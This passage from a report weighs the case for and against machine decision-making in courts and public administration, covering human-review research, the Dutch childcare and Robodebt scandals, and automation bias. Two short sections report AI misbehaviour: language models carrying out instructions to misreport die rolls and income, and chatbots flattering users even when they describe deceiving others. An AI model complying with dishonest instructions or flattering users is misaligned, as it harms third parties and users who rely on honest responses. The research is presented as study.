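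Susienka's argument also depends on human decision-makers actually giving people recognition. The Israeli parole judges had about six minutes for each prisoner, which left little time to consider what a refusal would mean for the prisoner's life. If Susienka is right, many defendants today don't get what courts owe them, and a right to a human decision would not help unless it included a right to the judge's attention. Using machines for routine work could give judges more time to give that attention.

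Recognition doesn't always require the decision-maker to work out the answer herself, either. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a laboratory can still sit down with the patient, explain it and take responsibility for the treatment she recommends. Susienka objects to officials who pass on a result without adopting it as their own judgement, and she doubts that people who can override a machine would often do so. The report later discusses how human reviewers behave in practice and whether they end up taking the blame for machines.

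Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, for example when the alternative is a long delay. She also would not forbid a machine to someone who prefers one after suffering from biased officials. This second concession fits her claim that the court owes the defendant recognition, since he can choose to do without something owed to him. It fits less well with her claim that machine decisions weaken judges' and citizens' sense of responsibility, because that would give other people an interest in what he chooses. Susienka would let public deliberation settle which decisions need protection.

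### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq as an advocate of such a right, but Huq argues against it in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He starts from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The article gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them.

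Huq considers decisions that a state makes in large numbers and has good records for, such as those about welfare and bail. People design and test the automated systems that make these decisions and choose their data, so in one sense a human is always involved. He argues that a right to a human decision means something only if it requires a person to step in after the machine has classified someone.

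Huq doubts that such a person would do more for dignity. An applicant for welfare may have to describe her failures to a powerful stranger, who may dislike her or rush her through. A machine does not look down on her. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that some users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. His argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes human contact is always respectful, but it doesn't fully answer Susienka, because not being humiliated is different from being recognised as an equal.

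The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor's, which he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. A right to a human decision seems to be what people in her position need.

Huq replies that we have to count everyone who would use the right. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of those 100 appeal, and a human reviewer corrects 40 of the mistakes. But 200 people whom the machine rightly refused also appeal, and the reviewer wrongly accepts 50 of them. After the appeals, 110 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong instead of 100. Huq expects that wealth and education will often be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of their case. Psyche's *What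 should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's deserved low grades raised.

He also points to the United States federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

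However, the count of errors gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If leaving an eligible family without a home is twice as bad as housing an ineligible one, the appeals in the example prevent 80 units of harm and cause 50, so they are worth having. Huq is right that wrongly granting an appeal can deprive someone else of a home. But weighing that harm takes a value judgement, as does setting the cutoff for bail.

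Huq also considers the demand to be treated as an individual, which he finds stronger when a decision assigns blame than when it makes a prediction. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably believe that the screen is blue now, but he would believe this even if it weren't. A friend looking at the screen would notice if it weren't blue. Statistics have the same weakness as the owner's evidence. They may be good enough for predicting who will miss a court date, but they are a poor basis for blame. If courts convicted a man because 90% of men like him were guilty, he would gain nothing by obeying the law, since he would be convicted either way.

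Huq treats this as the state's problem, because the state wants to deter crime. The innocent man surely has his own complaint, that nothing he did could have changed the verdict. But he is objecting to the use of statistics alone, so his complaint would apply equally to a human judge who relied only on them. It would not apply to a machine that examined the fingerprints and the witness statements.

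Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. "Calibrated" has a broader meaning here than in the dispute over COMPAS. The system must avoid relying on flawed data, meet industry performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. According to Psyche, this right doesn't entitle people to a correct decision in their own case, and reviewers should look at how the tool performs overall and how it could improve.

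This would help the next thousand applicants more than a single appeal would, but it offers less to Taylor, who needed somewhere to live. Individual appeals also help to reveal faults in the system, as Huq briefly acknowledges. An agency could therefore offer appeals to people who can point to a specific error in their records and run regular audits for everyone.

Huq and Susienka disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huq says that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, at least "until it is possible to settle morals by machine", which for now leaves most trials to people. A machine that judged moral questions as well as the best judge would remove Huq's main reason for this limit, but Susienka's objection would remain.

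### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a political version of Susienka's appeal to shared vulnerability in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be open to having similar decisions made about them, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a man of burglary could one day be on trial herself, and knowing this may make her judge in the spirit of "there but for the grace of God go I". They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants, because a machine can't go to prison and so can't judge anyone in this spirit.

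The role-reversibility argument, that a judge and the person judged should be able to change places, doesn't depend on accuracy, so it applies even if the machine judges well. It fits juries best, because courts draw jurors from the same public as defendants. It fits some human judges badly. An American immigration judge is not going to apply for asylum in the United States, so she could not easily change places with an asylum seeker. If role-reversibility is a strict requirement, it counts against her as well as the machine.

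In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve these ends in another way. For instance, one reason for judges to live under the laws they apply is that they might otherwise favour their own class. A machine that belonged to no class would not need this check, though the company that built it might still need it. The reply is less convincing if what matters is the relationship itself, in which citizens govern one another and nobody stands permanently above the rest. Whether that relationship is essential to democratic legitimacy is a question for the discussion of war, law and government.

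In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Mercy here means choosing to spare someone a punishment that the law allows. One reason to agree is that if a court programmed a machine to release every dying prisoner, those prisoners would be entitled to release, and nobody is entitled to mercy. But a language model could recommend leniency case by case, without such a rule. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would then have to show that leniency is not really mercy when it comes from something that could never need leniency itself.

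Huq argues instead that because nobody is entitled to mercy, the hope of it cannot support a right to a human decision. He is right about individual rights, but a society may still want courts in which mercy is possible. It would then have to accept some noise, because whether a prisoner receives mercy will depend partly on the judge.

### Who answers for the machine's mistakes?

Even a machine as good as the best judge will sometimes be wrong, and it may then be unclear whom to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" to describe a harm that no one can properly be held responsible for. He argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. When a machine learns from experience, its makers no longer fully determine its behaviour and its operators can't predict it, so it may be unfair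 to blame either.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon decides to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argued that its programmers are not to blame if they warned that it might attack the wrong targets, and that its commander is not to blame if he could not control which targets it chose. No one can punish the machine either, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

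The gap in responsibility may be smaller than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, because a person can be responsible for accepting the risk of a mistake without foreseeing that particular mistake. An official who introduces a machine knowing that it will wrongly jail about 100 people in every 1,000 may not be to blame for the error in one man's case, but she is responsible for the policy. The law can also make an agency pay compensation without finding anyone at fault. This would help the man who spent weeks in jail, though it might not satisfy him if he wants somebody to admit wronging him.

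Susienka separates her concern from this debate about responsibility gaps, which appear when something goes wrong. The loss she describes remains even if every decision turns out well. Naming an official to answer for mistakes would therefore not meet her objection, unless that official also took each decision seriously as their own.

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps can be welcome in tragic choices, where every option wrongs someone or leaves a serious moral claim unmet. For example, a doctor might have one ventilator and two patients who need it equally. Whichever patient she chooses, she may feel guilty about the other for years, and the other patient's family may blame her. Letting a machine choose could spare her the guilt and the blame. Danaher accepts that such gaps also have drawbacks, so he does not recommend them everywhere.

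Danaher and Susienka describe the same burden, but he regards it as a harm that we may sometimes relieve, while she regards bearing it as part of what a doctor owes her patients. Danaher's view seems more plausible in the ventilator case, because the patients' claims are equal and more agonising would not produce a better choice. Hospitals could even toss a coin. His view is less plausible at a bail hearing, where the father's claim differs from the public's and the judge can give the father reasons for her decision. Even in the ventilator case, the family of the patient who dies may want someone to explain why the hospital left the choice to a machine. The hospital's director could explain this because she decided to use the machine, even though she didn't choose which patient would live.

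## What do machine decisions do to trust and social cohesion?

When a patient dies after a hospital left a choice to a machine, the family may want to know why it did so. Neighbours and future patients who hear about it may want to know too, and may trust the hospital less afterwards. Trust and willingness to cooperate are part of social cohesion, and the way decisions are made can affect both in several ways. It can make people more or less willing to accept decisions that go against them. It can change how they treat one another, for instance by making it easier to cheat. It can also determine whether mistakes are spread across the population or fall repeatedly on the same people.

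### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is made, apart from its outcome. The American psychologist Tom Tyler used it to explain why people obey the law. In 1984 he surveyed 1,575 residents of Chicago by telephone, and about half of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and this belief in legitimacy mattered more than whether they expected to be caught. Their view of these authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they got what they wanted. In later work Tyler emphasised four things: a chance to tell one's side (voice), neutral use of the rules, respectful treatment, and confidence that the authority means well.

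Having a say matters to people even when it cannot change the result. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who commented afterwards, too late to change the target, still rated the procedure as fairer than those who could not comment did. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia explain in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that letting people speak acknowledges that they belong to the community, but this works only if they feel heard.

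Much of this research relies on surveys, and people who already like the courts may be more likely both to call them fair and to obey the law. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that nobody had established that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law. A safer conclusion is that unfair procedures make people resent a decision.

### The fairness gap

A machine could plausibly be neutral, but people may not give it credit for that. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, report nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They objected partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. The researchers tried limiting the machine to giving advice, among other remedies, but people can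 resist advice too. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people distrust advisers who recommend whatever produces the best overall result, and that they expect machines to give such advice.

Chen and colleagues measured how much less fair people think a machine judge is than a human one. They asked 1,710 Americans to read about John Smith, who was seeking a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the factors. In the machine's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than a human's on a scale from 1 to 7. The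 gap was not significantly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera, although sentencing involves moral judgement and the camera dispute was about a smudge.

In a second experiment, 5,086 people read only the bail story. Replacing the human judge with an algorithm lowered the fairness rating by 0.58 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.29 and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30. The hearing helped the machine about as much as it helped the human judge. Participants therefore rated a machine that offered both improvements about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". This effect could matter for small claims that an official now settles on paper without a hearing. At a bail hearing the defendant can already speak, and a human judge who also explained her decision clearly would still seem fairer than the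 machine.

Participants' beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, and beliefs about its thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had felt able to voice his arguments for only 2%. If these estimates are right, people might accept machine judges once they saw good evidence that the machines were accurate. But participants had already read that the algorithm was highly accurate, and many evidently doubted it. The estimates also assume that nothing unmeasured affected both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, which the researchers call a strong assumption that is impossible to verify.

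The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having one's argument heard, because they compute and do not deliberate. In the experiments, however, a hearing before a machine did raise the ratings, which is evidence against this argument as a prediction about feelings. The experiments are weaker evidence about real defendants, because participants read about John's hearing and did not lose a case of their own. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge a danger in the result. A government could hold long hearings that never change the machine's decision, or give reassuring but false explanations, and people might accept its decisions without being treated any more fairly.

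### Enforcing rules and making them

People object less to a machine that enforces moral rules than to one that makes them. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues asked 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Participants rated whether a human or an AI would bring about more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 47 when the company needed someone to apply outside standards it had already adopted, and 34 when it needed someone to decide what the standards should be. Participants therefore favoured the human in both roles, though only slightly for enforcement.

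Four earlier experiments in the series were more favourable to the AI. Participants who read that an AI was checking a company's ethics were usually more willing to buy from the company than those who read that a human executive was doing so. In a version about a bank, they also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives, rating these at 3.0 out of 7 compared with 4.4 for the executive. However, the stories mentioned that executives earned more when profits rose, so the experiments compared a machine with a person who had a conflict of interest. A judge whose salary doesn't depend on her decisions should not arouse that suspicion.

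This trust is also easy to lose. When Nyilasy and colleagues told participants that the checker had previously put profit before ethics, willingness to buy fell by about 1.3 points out of 7, whether the checker was a human or an AI. Even if a machine has no interests of its own, the organisation that configures it usually does. If the rule is unjust or illegal, enforcing it impartially only applies the injustice to more people.

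### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known European example involved a harsh rule and a discriminatory model. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded childcare benefits back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it treated as fraudsters. Some faced demands for tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later.

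The software used a model trained on earlier applications to give each new one a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk, and judged this discriminatory and unlawful. According to Amnesty International, the officials could not see why an application had scored highly. The model did not decide who had committed fraud or how much anyone had to repay.

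Officials did a great deal of harm without the model. When fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency, they stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used it, before finding out whether any individual parent had done anything wrong. They also refused normal repayment plans to parents they had labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

The law made small mistakes ruinous. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a mother had received €10,000 in benefits and could not prove that she had paid the last €500 of her own share, the tax authority demanded the whole €10,000 back rather than a proportionate sum. It claimed that the law left it no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it changed its interpretation. The judges who upheld the harsh reading for years were human and had the files in front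 of them. The scandal is therefore poor evidence for premise 3, the claim that people grasp fairness and machines do not.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically, without artificial intelligence. The government compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

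A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would apply that average to every fortnight she was on benefits, even though she earned nothing in those fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, it would calculate an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in all, when she actually owed nothing.

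The software did this arithmetic exactly as officials had designed it to. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that it was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not comply with the law, but cabinet approved the scheme based on a proposal that left out the need to change the law. Officials also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Staff had previously used their powers to get wage records from employers, but the scheme expected recipients to find payslips that were sometimes years old. Unlike in the Dutch case, the law was sound and the government broke it.

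A single official who averaged incomes would have made the same mistake, but not as often. A Senate inquiry heard that the agency had increased its checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. By the time the government abandoned the method, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme continued even though Colleen Taylor, who worked on it, warned her superiors in 2017 that it was raising false debts. Tribunal members also repeatedly ruled against it, but the government neither appealed against those rulings nor changed its practice.

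The effect of such scandals on trust is difficult to measure. Dutch surveys recorded a steep fall in trust in the government during 2021, but pandemic restrictions and the longest cabinet formation in the country's history may also have contributed. A loss of trust is more plausible among the people wrongly accused, because they had told the truth to an authority that treated them as cheats, and many would need a good reason to cooperate with it again.

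### When every institution makes the same mistake

Robodebt was one government's scheme, but the same kind of harm can arise without a central plan if many institutions buy the same model. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject this person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same screening program on identical applications, it is 1 in 5.

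| Employers who wrongly reject the applicant | Applicants, independent screeners | Applicants, identical screeners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 328 | 800 |
| One | 410 | 0 |
| Two | 205 | 0 |
| Three | 51 | 0 |
| Four | 6 | 0 |
| All five | 0 (0.3 on average) | 200 |

Both columns contain 1,000 wrongful rejections. The identical screeners wrongly reject fewer applicants, but they shut 200 qualified people out of every job, and those people may reasonably conclude that trying is pointless. An auditor who examined one employer at a time, or who applied the mathematical fairness criteria discussed earlier, would miss this because each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases.

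Human screeners, like judges, differ in their decisions, so someone wrongly rejected by one may be accepted by another. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may wrong nobody, but that the same arbitrary rule becomes a serious wrong when it excludes someone from much of the job market.

Real cases lie between the two columns. Human employers share prejudices, as the experiment with fictitious applications showed, so their mistakes are not independent either. Different companies' models are not identical, but they may learn from similar data. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text, and found that all the available systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements to a single system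 rarely helped in those cases. Institutions could reduce the problem by using different models and by letting people rejected by one model reapply under another method.

### Cheating through a machine

Cohesion also depends on people being honest with one another when nobody is checking. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether machines make such honesty less likely. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned from 1 cent for reporting a one up to 6 cents for a six. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

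Participants reported die rolls less honestly when they delegated the reporting to a machine, and how much less depended on how they instructed it. Among those who had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", about 75% stayed honest. About half of those who chose data to train the machine chose honest data. Among those who only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without seeing themselves as cheats.

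Participants then wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human helper or a language model. In the die game, they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. In a second game, participants earned money and paid a 35% tax on the income they reported, which went to the Red Cross. They instructed machines to declare 83% of their income and humans to declare 85%.

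The larger difference was in how often people and machines obeyed. Human helpers carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they were paid to comply. Across four models from 2023 and 2024, machines carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. A general reminder about fairness had limited effect. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's own instructions worked best, but this is impractical because someone would have to foresee each kind of cheating. Newer models may refuse more often, and the sums were tiny. But the dial resembles the way organisations set targets. A minister can tell an agency's system to maximise recovered payments without telling anyone to invent a debt, and the system may not refuse as a clerk might.

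### Flattery and quarrels

Machines can also affect how people treat friends and relatives. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. This flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, might be harmless if users recognised it.

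Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering one became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings has a reason to make it more flattering. The researchers measured what people said they would do and did not track how the conflicts ended. A friend can flatter too, but often knows the other person and may hear their side.

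### The Habermas Machine

A language model can instead be used to help people who disagree find something they can all accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion. About five people each write their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement. The participants criticise it in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised version.

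More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and independent judges rated them clearer and fairer. Group members also agreed with one another more after the process than before. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the criticisms of those who disagreed, rather than reflecting only the majority's views.

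The human mediators were other participants who received a bonus for writing well, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. The system also did not check whether the opinions rested on true beliefs. Participants wrote to the machine and not to each other, which may save time but loses part of the value of discussion. Two neighbours who argue about a housing plan may each learn that the other is reasonable, even if they fail to agree. Approving a well-drafted statement on a screen does not give people that experience, and the experiments did not test whether participants trusted their opponents more afterwards.

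Later projects have used language models with larger groups. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky proposed ideas for its future and voted on one another's proposals, and tools from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw sorted and summarised the results. Large majorities supported more than half of the ideas. However, the participants were volunteers, and agreement is easiest to find this way on matters that few people dispute, such as better roads. A government could use a summary to learn where its citizens stand on a question like assisted dying, but the losing side would still have to live with the law. They would have better reason to accept it if they had been able to argue with the people who made it.

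## Does a human reviewer keep the decision in human hands?

Many institutions have a machine recommend and a person approve, so that there is still someone to argue with. For example, a judge orders jail based on a risk score, or a caseworker stops benefit payments after a program flags a claim. This can combine the machine's accuracy with a person's judgement only if the person assesses each recommendation instead of approving it automatically.

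A reviewer who approves a machine's recommendation makes a real decision only under certain conditions. She needs enough time, and a caseworker who has to clear 240 flagged claims in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. She needs information, including the reasons for the flag, which the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit applications could not see. She needs the competence to notice when the machine is wrong and the authority to overrule it. Colleen Taylor could see that Robodebt was raising false debts, but she could only warn her superiors. Finally, the reviewer must not be penalised for disagreeing. She will learn to follow the machine if her managers blame her for mistakes she makes against its advice and excuse those she makes by following it.

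An agency can't use approval rates to tell whether its reviewers are making the decisions themselves. A reviewer who approves 98% of recommendations may be signing without reading, or may be carefully checking a machine that is usually right. To find out, the agency could plant some recommendations it knows are wrong and see how many the reviewer rejects.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong instructions when instruments they knew to be reliable showed something else.

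Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When that rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

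People can also trust a machine too little and ignore its good advice. Human review should therefore be judged by whether reviewers accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If the spread is 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

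| Combination compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, got better results than the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most oversight laws are designed for.

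Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. In the hotel task, they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both results.

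This finding weakens the usual reason for having a reviewer. Agencies tend to buy a machine because it predicts better than their staff, and when it does, staff who check it tend to make the results worse. Showing people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence made no significant difference. The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a bail judge does. In tasks such as writing or drawing, people and AI together did slightly better, though the gain was not statistically significant.

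Newer AI has not removed the problem. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this analysis, and the authors checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the exact figures are less certain than those from 2024.

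All these experiments needed a measure of good performance. A court can learn from them how a reviewer affects the accuracy of its predictions, but not whether a person should be the one to weigh a daughter's need for her father.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States who saw an algorithm's recommendation but could overrule it. A judge may overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more people in general, which is not a mistake about anyone's risk, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. As in the New York bail study, they had to estimate how jailed defendants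 would have behaved, using similar defendants assigned more or less at random to other judges.

The judges who overruled the algorithm were making their own decisions, not showing automation bias, but their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

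The other tenth did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants whose files looked similar, so they probably did better because of how they used information outside the file. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release, although that case gave them almost no information about the current defendant. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Some people can evidently spot unusual but important facts that a formula misses, but a court can't assume its judges are among them.

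A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was kinder to the judge and harder on the machine. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The tool scored defendants on their age and nine facts about their criminal history, and then recommended either release on a signature or cash bail. A longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), gives the results in full:

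| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge chose release, tool recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose bail, tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5%, but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the tool alone would have meant demanding bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The results favour the judge alone over the tool alone if demanding bail from such a person is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. Blackstone's ratio would put that figure at 10. If the figure is below 1.78, the results favour neither.

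The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Dane County recommendation also depended on a cutoff, which reflected how much risk the county would accept. In cases the judge decided without the recommendation, it would have been to require bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge required it 25.2% of the time. A tool that ranks people well can still be too harsh if someone sets its cutoff too low. The Dane County figures are also interim and cover only one county.

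Recommendations can influence judges without improving their predictions. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. The economist Alex Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive recommendations, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. She argues that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has less to fear if the release goes wrong. Elections may have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the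 vote. Afterwards they returned to their old habits, and misconduct had hardly changed. In both cases the condition about penalties fails, because judges were protecting themselves.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions overall.

### When the machine gives moral reasons

A judge who uses a risk score still makes the moral part of the decision, but a language model can give a moral verdict and reasons for it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested how such verdicts affect people. The 165 participants, all in Russia, responded to 18 trolley-style moral dilemmas. Before answering, some heard other people on a video call, all of them actors, answer unanimously. Others heard recordings in a robotic voice that they believed came from an AI. The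 recordings gave either just an answer or an answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what most people think right.

On the study's index, where a lower number means more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but groups of about 40 are too small to show that the two influences were equal. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. More than half of the spoken answers in the human group differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. People apparently went along with the actors to avoid standing out, while those who followed the AI's reasons seem to have believed them.

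Explanations may not keep reviewers independent. A judge needs to see the machine's reasons to check them, but those reasons can also persuade her to accept a bad verdict, and she may not notice their influence. One participant said that the AI knew more about morality than they did, but also that the final decision had been entirely their own.

The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it. According to the paper, its index measured distance from the answers of a control group who had heard nobody else's opinion. If so, a low score would show independence instead of conformity. The researchers presumably measured distance from the scripted answers, but the text doesn't make this clear. Being persuaded by reasons is also not a fault if people think them through as Hills asks.

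### Who gets the blame

A reviewer who can't control the outcome may still have to answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for the plane even while software controls almost everything it does.

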